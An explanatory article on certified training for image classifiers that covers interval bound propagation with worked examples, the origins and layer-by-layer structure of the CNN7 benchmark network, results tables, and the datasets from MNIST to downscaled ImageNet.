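# Standard networks and datasets in certified training benchmarks

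## What certified training is and how its methods are compared

Certified training trains a neural network so that a computer program can afterwards prove that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take in the pixel values of a picture and return one score, or logit, for each class, such as aeroplane, cat or truck. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. If a classifier has had only ordinary training, someone with access to it can usually compute a change to the pixels, often too slight for a person to see, that makes the answer wrong. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

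Researchers compare certified training methods mostly on one convolutional network, CNN7, and a few image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to a scaled-down version of ImageNet. Whether these comparisons hold for larger networks and harder images depends first on what the published numbers measure.

### Perturbations, attacks and proofs

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation radius, written ε, is the limit on that change. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets every value in the picture move independently by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares, so an attacker limited by ℓ2 can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The same perturbation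 can have very different sizes under the two norms. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. Benchmarks for certified training almost always use ℓ∞.

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls the picture back inside the allowed radius after each step. Adversarial training trains the network on such examples, and the resulting networks resist known attacks well. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small convolutional network and a handwritten 8. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts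 found no adversarial example within a radius of 0.1, but an exhaustive search of the same region found one that the network classified as a 2.

Two figures summarise a trained network. Standard accuracy, also called natural or clean accuracy, is the share of unmodified test pictures that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier proves that no change within the radius alters the answer. Many papers also report adversarial accuracy, the share that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks the researchers tried. The share that is truly robust lies between certified and adversarial accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports a certified accuracy of 64.41% and an adversarial accuracy of 67.69% at a radius of 2/255 for one network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small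 colour pictures in ten classes. For about 3% of the test pictures, therefore, the verifier found no proof of robustness and the attacks found no change that caused an error.

With adversarial training, the verifier leaves nearly all the images that survive the attack undecided. At 8/255, the PGD-trained network in CTBENCH has a standard accuracy of 78.71%, an adversarial accuracy of 35.93% and a certified accuracy of about zero. The certified figure comes from only ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds. De Palma (2026) tested 500 images in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* and certified 1.2% of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255. Many of the uncertified images may well be safe, but the verifier could not prove it. Certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove.

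### Interval bound propagation by hand

The cheapest proof technique, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each input value by an interval and pushes the intervals through the network one layer at a time. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant b, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and half-width r:

new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W|r

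Here |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, acts on the two ends of each interval separately. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7

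Let y be the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, so the classification is correct whenever y is positive. The input is x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, which gives y = 0.3, and the radius is 0.1.

| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
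| h₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| y | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The network is robust at this input, since y never falls below 0.1, but IBP cannot prove it. Every interval before the last line is exact. In the last line, the lower end, −0.1, combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. No input produces both, because h₁ is smallest only when both inputs are 0.4 and h₂ is largest only when x₁ is 0.6. IBP still allows the combination because it does not track that both neurons depend on the same x₁. For a general radius ε, the true minimum of y is 0.3 − 2ε and the IBP bound is 0.3 − 4ε, so the network is robust for any radius below 0.15, but IBP proves this only below 0.075.

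Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, generalize this point for networks without ReLUs. The exact half-width of a two-layer network's output is |W₂W₁|ε, and IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP's half-width can be larger because it takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so terms of opposite sign can't cancel. Without its ReLUs, the example reduces to y = 2x₂ − 0.7, which has a half-width of 0.2, but IBP returns 0.4. The error compounds in deeper networks. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers widen their intervals by a factor of 10 to 100.

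A stronger verifier can settle the example by checking two cases separately. The uncertainty comes from h₂, which is an unstable neuron, meaning that its ReLU may be on or off within the radius. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂ − 0.7. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7. In both cases y is at least 0.1, so it is always positive and the proof is complete. This method, called branch and bound, can in principle decide every picture, but each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. Researchers therefore set a time limit per picture and count any picture still undecided as a failure.

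### From bounds to a training loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For the two-class example the standard choice, cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e^(−y)). A robust network should have a low loss at the worst input within the radius, but finding that input exactly is as hard as verification. Gowal and colleagues use the IBP bounds in its place. They give the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest, and compute the loss from those. In the example the loss is 0.554 at the unmodified input, 0.644 at the true worst case and 0.744 from the IBP bounds. The last figure can never be lower than the second, so driving it down drives down the true worst case too. Their full training loss is a weighted sum:

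loss = κ × (loss on the unmodified input) + (1 − κ) × (loss from the IBP bounds)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls, typically to ½, while the radius grows from zero to its target. Without this gradual schedule, training tends to be unstable.

Training on the IBP loss lowers standard accuracy because it penalises the network for outcomes that no input can cause, like the −0.1 above. The weights have to change to rule these out, either by shrinking or by taking on sign patterns where nothing cancels, and both changes limit what the network can represent. Mao and colleagues showed that for IBP to be exact on a two-layer linear network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined weight matrix are free, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10.

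CTBENCH shows how much standard accuracy certified training can lose on CIFAR-10. CNN7 reaches a standard accuracy of 91.27% with ordinary training, 78.71% with PGD training at 8/255 and 48.51% with IBP training at the same radius. The PGD and IBP networks have about the same accuracy under attack (35.93% and 35.48%). IBP's further loss of 30 points therefore brings robustness that can be proved, but hardly any extra resistance to known attacks.

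Using tighter bounds during training mostly makes results worse. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the optimisation problem, which becomes harder as the bounds become more precise. As a result, IBP is still at the core of all recent leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

The newer methods mix IBP with adversarial training. SABR, from Müller and colleagues, first runs an attack to find a high-loss point within the radius, then applies IBP to a small box around that point, which keeps the intervals narrow. TAPS, from Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, splits the network in two. It uses IBP to compute a box of possible outputs from the first part, then runs an attack within that box to find the values that most increase the loss after the second part.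 IBP overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, is simpler. It adds the two losses, with weights of 1 − α for the attack and α for IBP. In the worked example, if the attack finds the true worst case, the result lies between 0.644 and 0.744. On CIFAR-10, the paper sets α to 0.004 at a radius of 2/255 and to 0.5 at 8/255.

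None of the three losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the true worst case. This does not weaken the final certificate, because the verifier checks the finished network however it was trained. It is less clear why the mixtures work. The SABR and TAPS papers attribute their success to a closer approximation of the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested that explanation on held-out CIFAR-10 images and found that the α with the smallest approximation error was often not the best one. For CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, choosing α by approximation error at 2/255 gave a certified accuracy of 61.12%. Choosing it by the losses themselves gave 63.70%, but lowered standard accuracy by 2 points. They argue that the mixtures work because they allow a smooth transition between the two kinds of loss, and their results are at least evidence that precision is not the full explanation.

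The mixed methods also depend much more on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues tested one MTL-IBP network, at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with three verifiers. Branch and bound with up to 1,800 seconds per image certified 63.24% of the test set. A faster check, which takes the better of IBP and a bound that tracks linear relations between neurons, certified 51.35%, and IBP alone certified none. For the network trained at 8/255, where training gives IBP far more weight, the corresponding figures are 35.44%, 34.64% and 34.64%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

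### Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

Lipschitz networks are one of two other families of methods that produce certificates. A Lipschitz network has a known limit L on how fast its output can change, so moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L × d. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents the resulting certificate as a margin bound. In the worked example, the margin is 0.3 and L is 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, so the answer is safe for any input change below 0.15, which is the exact limit in this case. If the designer knows only a separate limit for each layer and multiplies them, L becomes 4 and the provable radius drops to 0.075, the same as with IBP. De Palma notes that Lipschitz methods work best for ℓ2 perturbations, although a specialised ℓ∞ design called SortNet beats the IBP-based methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

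Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, lets an ordinary classifier label each copy and takes the majority vote. A larger lead for the winning label guarantees that the vote will withstand a larger perturbation, usually measured in ℓ2. Because the vote count comes from a sample, the certificate has a small stated probability of error. The method needs only the classifier's answers, so it places few demands on the network's design. Bound propagation is more restrictive. Until very recently it worked only for a narrow range of architectures, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security.

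### What a results table contains

A typical table in this literature lists the dataset, the radius, the training method and the two accuracies, with the network in its own column or in the caption. The rows below come from CTBENCH, where Mao and colleagues retrained each method under a common set-up. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images.

| Dataset | Radius | Network | Training method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
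|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN7 | PGD | 88.67% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN7 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN7 | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN7 | TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN7 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN7 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN7 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% |
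| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CNN7 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CNN7 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% |

Certified accuracies are comparable only at the same radius, and small gaps may reflect only random variation between training runs. At 8/255, IBP and MTL-IBP differ by 0.13 points in certified accuracy, but when De Palma trained CC-IBP six times at that radius, the 95% confidence interval for its mean certified accuracy was ±0.39 points. Each row also records a single choice of settings. A different α would change the same method's standard and certified accuracies, which is why Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers should compare whole trade-off curves.

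A table like this ranks training methods on a single network, CNN7, with images of at most 64 by 64 pixels and a few fixed radii. The ranking and the margins between methods might be different with a much larger network or a dataset of a thousand classes.

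## CNN7 and how it became the standard network

The network now called CNN7 appeared in 2018 under the name "large". Gowal and colleagues trained it with IBP, alongside a small and a medium network, and it had more neurons than any previously verified network. In 2026 researchers still rank new methods on almost the same seven-layer network, although it is now small in some respects by the standards of ordinary image classification.

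### From two convolutions to five

CNN7 has convolutional layers and fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small windows of weights, called filters, across the picture, and each filter produces one channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes in every value from the layer before.

The line of networks that led to CNN7 began with a much smaller one, used in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017). It had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons and an output layer. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it reached a certified accuracy of 94.18% at a radius of 0.1. The only other guarantee then available was 65%, from a concurrent method limited to two-layer fully connected networks. Training took about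 five hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Most of the computation in Wong and Kolter's method goes into bounding the neurons' inputs. The method encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains its graph between the neuron's lower and upper bounds. This turns the search for the worst case into a linear program, and one backward pass through a slightly modified network bounds its solution. But each triangle requires bounds on that neuron's input, which take a separate pass for every input value and every unstable neuron in the earlier layers. For a CIFAR-10 image, the input values alone require 3,072 passes.

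In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Kolter and two colleagues replaced most of these passes with an estimate. They sent a fixed number of random vectors through the network, usually 50, and took a median of the results, so the computation grew in proportion to the number of neurons rather than its square. They could then train a larger plain network and a residual one, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past the next few layers. More capacity did not reliably help. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 20.75% for the small network, 16.57% for the large one and 21.78% for the residual one. They attributed this to the bound acting as a penalty on the weights, strong enough to push many filters to zero.

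IBP removed most of the computational overhead, which allowed Gowal and colleagues to train a network with 230,000 ReLU neurons. The table lists the published network sizes for CIFAR-10, with the output layer counted as a fully connected layer.

| Source | Name in the source | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Parameters | ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* | small | 2 | 2 | 214,918 | 6,244 |
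| *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* | large | 4 | 3 | 2,466,858 | 62,464 |
| Gowal and colleagues | small | 2 | 2 | 471,000 | 8,300 |
| Gowal and colleagues | medium | 4 | 3 | 1.2 million | 47,000 |
| Gowal and colleagues | large | 5 | 2 | 17 million | 230,000 |

Gowal and colleagues call their small and medium networks equivalent to the earlier small and large ones, but the counts show that they differ in detail. Their medium and large networks both have seven layers with weights. The large one has more filters and halves the height and width of the image only once, while the medium one halves them twice. As a result, the medium network passes 1,600 values to its first fully connected layer, and the large one passes 32,768.

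Gowal and colleagues used IBP to raise the best certified accuracy at 8/255 from 21.78% to 32.04%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, based on correspondence with Gowal's team, that the 32.04% result required an extra adversarial training loss and that IBP reached 27.09% without it.

Zhang and colleagues kept all three networks and renamed them DM-small, DM-medium and DM-large, after DeepMind. Their own method, CROWN-IBP, uses IBP for the hidden layers and a tighter linear bound for the final scores, and in most settings it gradually shifts to pure IBP during training. It reached a certified accuracy of 33.06% at 8/255 on DM-large. Their main table includes only DM-large because, they say, it performs best in every setting. In their appendix, however, DM-medium did better than DM-large with plain IBP at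 2/255, reaching 46.32% against 44.81%. With CROWN-IBP, DM-large was the best of the three at both radii, and it was the one later papers adopted.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) made the last change to the design in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, adding batch normalization after every layer except the output. During training, batch normalization uses the current batch of images to rescale each channel to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. Earlier versions had it in some layers or none. For example, a 2020 version from Xu and colleagues had it after the convolutions but not after the fully connected layer.

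Normalizing the hidden fully connected layer as well as the convolutions improved both certified and standard accuracy in Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with plain IBP at 8/255. Certified accuracy was 30.57% without normalization, 30.79% with normalization after the convolutions only, and 32.99% with it after the hidden fully connected layer too. Standard accuracy was 42.92%, 42.79% and 46.20%, respectively. Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to having fewer neurons that are off for every allowed input. Such a neuron always outputs zero, which leaves IBP nothing to overestimate, so training tends to switch neurons off and the network loses capacity. With the rest of their method in place, 90.6% of neurons were off without normalization and 75.9% with it.

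The SABR (2022) and TAPS (2023) papers adopted this version, as did De Palma and colleagues for MTL-IBP and Mao and colleagues for CTBENCH. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025), on networks that stay certifiable after compression, specifies the same seven layers. De Palma still used the network in February 2026, as did Kaulen and colleagues in June.

### The network layer by layer

Every convolution in CNN7 uses 3×3 filters and pads its input with a one-pixel border of zeros, so that the output doesn't lose pixels at the edges. On CIFAR-10, only the third convolution has a stride of 2, meaning that its filters move two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width.

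A convolutional layer has (9 × input channels + 1) parameters per filter, and a fully connected layer has (inputs + 1) per neuron, where the 1 is the bias. Applying these rules to the specification in *Compression Aware Certified Training* gives the following counts for CIFAR-10.

| Layer | Output size | Parameters | ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 64 filters, stride 1 | 64 × 32 × 32 | 1,792 | 65,536 |
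| Convolution, 64 filters, stride 1 | 64 × 32 × 32 | 36,928 | 65,536 |
| Convolution, 128 filters, stride 2 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 73,856 | 32,768 |
| Convolution, 128 filters, stride 1 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 147,584 | 32,768 |
| Convolution, 128 filters, stride 1 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 147,584 | 32,768 |
| Fully connected, 512 neurons | 512 | 16,777,728 | 512 |
| Fully connected, output | 10 | 5,130 | none |
| Batch normalization, all layers | | 2,048 | none |
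| Total | | 17,192,650 | 229,888 |

The totals agree with the 17 million parameters and 230,000 hidden units that Gowal and colleagues published for "large". Shi and colleagues also describe a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs, which is 128 × 16 × 16 and confirms that the network shrinks the image only once.

The first fully connected layer of CNN7 holds 97.6% of the parameters but only 0.2% of the neurons, while the five convolutions hold 2.4% of the parameters and nearly all of the neurons. This is because a convolution reuses the same few weights at every position in the image, whereas each neuron in the fully connected layer has 32,768 weights of its own.

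The network changes slightly with the dataset. MNIST pictures have one channel and 28 by 28 pixels, so the first filters have fewer channels and the first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs. For the 64-by-64 pictures of TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues double the stride of the last convolution to reduce computation. Otherwise, the first fully connected layer would need 67 million weights. On downscaled ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, De Palma widened the 512-neuron layer to 1,024 to make it larger than the output. The counts below assume a stride of 2 in the last convolution for both datasets with 64-by-64 pictures. A multiply-add, the basic step of running a network, is one multiplication followed by one addition.

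| Dataset | Parameters | ReLU neurons | Multiply-adds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13.3 million | 176,128 | 114 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.2 million | 229,888 | 151 million |
| TinyImageNet | 17.3 million | 819,712 | 439 million |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1,024-neuron layer | 35.0 million | 820,224 | 457 million |

Papers also differ in which images they use to compute the mean and variance for batch normalization. Shi and colleagues use unmodified images, as does *Compression Aware Certified Training*. De Palma's implementation mainly uses adversarial examples. Networks listed as the same CNN7 in two papers can therefore behave somewhat differently.

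### In what sense the network is small

ResNet-18, a residual network common in ordinary image classification, shows why a single measure of size is misleading. The figures below are for its usual CIFAR-10 version, which starts with a 3-by-3 convolution of stride 1 and omits the early pooling step used for larger images.

| Measure on CIFAR-10 | CNN7 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17.2 million | 11.2 million |
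| Layers with weights, from input to output | 7 | 18 |
| Multiply-adds per picture | 151 million | 555 million |
| ReLU neurons | 229,888 | 557,056 |

CNN7 has about one and a half times as many parameters as ResNet-18 because of how the two networks end. ResNet-18 averages each of its last 512 channels down to a single number, so its output layer receives 512 values and needs only 5,130 parameters. CNN7 has no averaging step and passes all 32,768 values to the next layer. Its parameter count therefore mostly reflects the size of one layer and is a poor measure of how much processing the image receives.

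CNN7 is plainly small in depth, which matters for IBP in particular because the bounds usually widen at each layer. It is also the smaller network in computation, by a factor of 3.7. Nearly 90% of its multiply-adds are in the convolutions, which hold hardly any of its parameters.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on its number of ReLU neurons than on its number of parameters, because each unstable neuron may force the verifier to consider two cases. The TinyImageNet version of CNN7 has almost the same number of parameters as the CIFAR-10 version but 3.6 times as many neurons. The neuron count is only an upper limit on the difficulty, because training can make most neurons stable. In Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, 21.3% of neurons were always on and 75.9% always off, which leaves 2.8% unstable, or about 6,400 neurons if that share applies to the whole network.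 A network of the same size with ordinary training could have far more unstable neurons.

Batch normalization hardly affects any of these measures. After training, the mean and spread are constants, so a verifier can merge the operation into the layer before it. Batch normalization adds 2,048 parameters and no neurons to split.

### Why researchers settled on it

Before IBP, the computation needed for the bounds strictly limited network size. CNN7 has about 37 times as many ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10 as Wong and Kolter's small network, so a method whose computation grows with the square of the number of neurons would need about 1,360 times as much for CNN7. Random vectors made larger networks possible, but Gowal and colleagues still could not scale the convex method beyond their medium network. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with the same layers as DM-medium in 51,145 seconds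 (about 14 hours) with the convex method and random vectors, and in 1,407 seconds (about 23 minutes) with IBP.

Memory also limited the convex method. In Zhang and colleagues' test on a small MNIST network, it used four times as much memory as CROWN-IBP, even with random vectors.

Computation explains less about why CNN7 has remained the standard in the years since. IBP requires roughly as much computation as two ordinary passes through any network, so it does not favor CNN7 in particular. In Shi and colleagues' timings at the full radius on CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 55 seconds for CNN7 and 115 seconds for a wide residual network. Doubling the time matters to a researcher who has to train dozens of networks, but it does not rule out the larger network.

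Software probably didn't keep researchers on plain networks either. In 2018, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* already gave rules for residual connections and batch normalization, and the version of IBP that Gowal and colleagues described that year works for any monotonically increasing activation. These older papers are hard to reconcile with the narrow range of architectures that *Position* reports for bound propagation.

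The difficulty of verification is a stronger reason to use a modest network. Gowal and colleagues checked their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image before falling back on a weaker method. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 44.12% with IBP bounds alone to 50.02%. For downscaled ImageNet, they trained a wide residual network with 8 million parameters, fewer than half as many as CNN7, but 1.8 million hidden units. The exact solver was too slow for this network, so they reported only the IBP bound. Larger images account for part of the number of hidden units, but the example shows that a network with fewer parameters can be harder to verify. Verification time has become a more important constraint with methods such as MTL-IBP, which rely more on the verifier.

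CNN7 is large by the standards of verification research. The networks in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (October 2026), a paper on tighter proofs, have fewer than a million parameters. One of them has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, a 100-neuron layer and 166,406 parameters on MNIST, the same size as Wong and Kolter's network from nine years earlier.

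Training with IBP was also fragile, which made a network with a known recipe valuable. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with several settings. Under one setting, the worst IBP network had a certified accuracy of 2.07%, while the worst CROWN-IBP network reached 23.34%. A network that gave every picture the same answer would have scored 10%. These results show that success depended on the architecture as well as the method. CNN7 was not one of the eight networks, so they don't show that it is unusually stable.

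Shi and colleagues then greatly reduced the compute that recipe needed. Besides batch normalization, they introduced a new initialization and extra penalties early in training, and they cut the schedule from Gowal and colleagues' 3,200 passes to 160. One CIFAR-10 run on CNN7 took about 2.6 hours on a single GPU, against about 45 GPU-hours for the older IBP recipe. Any group with one ordinary GPU could now train the standard network, and the published code included working settings.

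Mao and colleagues write in CTBENCH that they use CNN7 for its accuracy, because Shi and colleagues found it uniformly better across settings. The original results support a weaker claim. Of the three architectures compared, CNN7 had the highest average certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 160 passes, 34.42% against 34.09% for the wide residual network, but after 70 passes the residual network was ahead by 0.10 points. CNN7 was still a reasonable choice in 2021, because it was at least as good as the alternatives and faster to train on CIFAR-10.

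Once several papers had used the network, later papers had a reason to use it too, so that their results could be compared with earlier tables. Zhang and colleagues reused Gowal's code and three architectures, and they trained on 32 Google TPU cores mainly to keep the comparison fair, although four GPUs gave similar results. Shi and colleagues likewise report the training time they saved on the same architecture.

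Some of the results that Shi and colleagues copied from earlier papers came from versions of CNN7 without full batch normalization. In their own test, adding it to the hidden fully connected layer raised certified accuracy by 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.0 point by which their average result beat the best earlier figure in their table. They also retrained IBP and CROWN-IBP with full normalization, and those runs are the safer comparison.

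The way papers justify using CNN7 suggests that habit plays a part, though habit is harder to document. De Palma and colleagues cite the network's widespread use, *Compression Aware Certified Training* cites similarity to prior work, and Kaulen and colleagues call it the *de facto* standard. Most of these citations lead back to Shi and colleagues' comparison of three architectures, which used plain IBP, CROWN-IBP and their own variant of IBP. That comparison predates SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, so it could not show which network suits them best. Kaulen and colleagues use CNN7 for their main results but also train narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions of it.

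## The datasets from MNIST to downscaled ImageNet

The network in these benchmarks has hardly changed since 2018, but the datasets range from greyscale handwritten digits to photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Papers usually give results in the order MNIST, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, downscaled ImageNet, and certified accuracy mostly falls in that order. The datasets differ in several ways at once, and some of the differences should make certification easier, so the drop alone doesn't show that the methods fail as the task gets larger.

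### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. Yann LeCun and colleagues assembled it in the 1990s from samples the US standards institute NIST had collected from census staff and high-school students. The small size of the images probably explains why certified training started with MNIST. Wong and Kolter's 2017 method needed a separate pass for every input value, which meant 784 passes for a digit, about a quarter as many as for a CIFAR-10 image.

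Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and later papers mostly kept 0.1 and 0.3. At a radius of 0.3, an attacker can change every pixel by up to 76 of the 255 brightness steps, which would be drastic for a photograph. It matters less for digits because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. After a change of 0.3, a black pixel is still darker than mid-grey and a white one still lighter, so a network that reacts only to that difference loses little accuracy. The limit for any dataset is 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can certify pictures from more than one class.

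Alex Krizhevsky published CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs, in 2009. Each of its ten classes has 5,000 training and 1,000 test images, according to *ASP* (2023). Certified training began using CIFAR-10 in 2018, and by October of that year Gowal and colleagues could compare their results with those of three other groups working on provable robustness. The perturbation radii were already 2/255 and 8/255. Adversarial training also used the larger radius. Gowal and colleagues list attack results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST from Madry and colleagues, who had made PGD training popular.

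Gowal and colleagues also used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs, at a radius of 0.01. It never became a standard benchmark, perhaps because it combines the digits of MNIST with the image size of CIFAR-10 and so adds little to those two datasets.

Researchers train on slightly altered copies of the photographs so that the network memorizes less. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues randomly flip CIFAR-10 pictures left to right, add a two-pixel black border and crop a random 32-by-32 window, which shifts the picture by up to two pixels. They leave MNIST as it is. They also normalize the colour pictures with the dataset's mean and standard deviation, but the radius still refers to pixel values between 0 and 1.

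Results tables give the radius used for testing, and the training radius is often larger. Mao and colleagues train at 0.2 for the MNIST test at 0.1, and try training radii up to 3/255 for the CIFAR-10 test at 2/255.

### TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet

Both of the larger datasets come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. TinyImageNet, the older of the two, dates from 2015 and was the dataset for a student competition, the Tiny ImageNet Visual Recognition Challenge (Galilai Group, *Tiny ImageNet*). It has 200 of the classes, with 500 training images each, at 64 by 64 pixels.

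Downscaled ImageNet differs from the original only in resolution. In *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) shrank every image to 64 by 64, 32 by 32 and 16 by 16 pixels. Training a strong model on the original took several GPU months, and CIFAR-10 was becoming too easy for ordinary training. The best networks had a 3% error rate on CIFAR-10, while a trained person had about 6%. The 64-by-64 version, which certified training uses, takes up 16 GB of disk space, compared with 145 GB for the original.

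Downscaled ImageNet was used in certified training before TinyImageNet. In October 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained a network with IBP on 64-by-64 ImageNet at a radius of 1/255 to show that the method could scale. Its certified accuracy was only 6.13%, but guessing would have given 0.1%, and nobody had proved any robustness on ImageNet before. TinyImageNet followed in 2020, when Xu, Shi and colleagues trained networks on both datasets at the same radius in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. A radius of 1/255 is still customary. It is the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can store, and certified accuracies were already so low that there was little room for a larger one.

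TinyImageNet has since become the usual final dataset. CTBENCH, Kaulen and colleagues, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* all stop there. De Palma still included downscaled ImageNet in February 2026. Compute is a likely reason for leaving it out, since its training set has almost 13 times as many images as TinyImageNet's.

Xu and colleagues trained on random 56-by-56 crops of the 64-by-64 images in both datasets and tested on the central crop. More recently, Mao and colleagues add a four-pixel black border and crop back to 64 by 64, so their networks receive the whole image at test time. The older networks received 23% fewer pixels, which left an attacker with 23% fewer to alter. Results from the two set-ups are therefore not strictly comparable, even at the same radius.

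### Loss fusion and the number of classes

Until 2020, the number of classes was an obstacle to the tighter training methods. To prove that a prediction is robust, a method must show that the correct class beats every other class, which takes 9 comparisons on CIFAR-10, 199 on TinyImageNet and 999 on ImageNet. These comparisons add little computation for IBP. CROWN-IBP, however, computes its linear bounds backwards from the output with separate coefficients for each class, so this step takes time proportional to K × r, where K is the number of classes and r is the time for an ordinary pass.

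Xu and colleagues removed the factor K with a technique they call loss fusion. Training needs only one number, the loss, so they bound that directly and skip the separate bounds on the comparisons. Let gᵢ be the score of the correct class minus the score of class i. The cross-entropy loss is then

loss = ln S, where S = exp(−g₁) + exp(−g₂) + … + exp(−g_K)

The correct class's difference from itself is zero, so it contributes 1 to the sum. Since the logarithm is increasing, an upper bound on S gives an upper bound on the loss.

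IBP first gives an interval for each gᵢ. Over that interval, the method replaces the curve exp(−gᵢ) with the straight line joining its two ends. The curve bends upwards, so the line never lies below it. The sum of these lines is a single linear expression, which the method carries back through the network once, whatever the number of classes. At the input, it takes the largest value the expression can reach within the radius.

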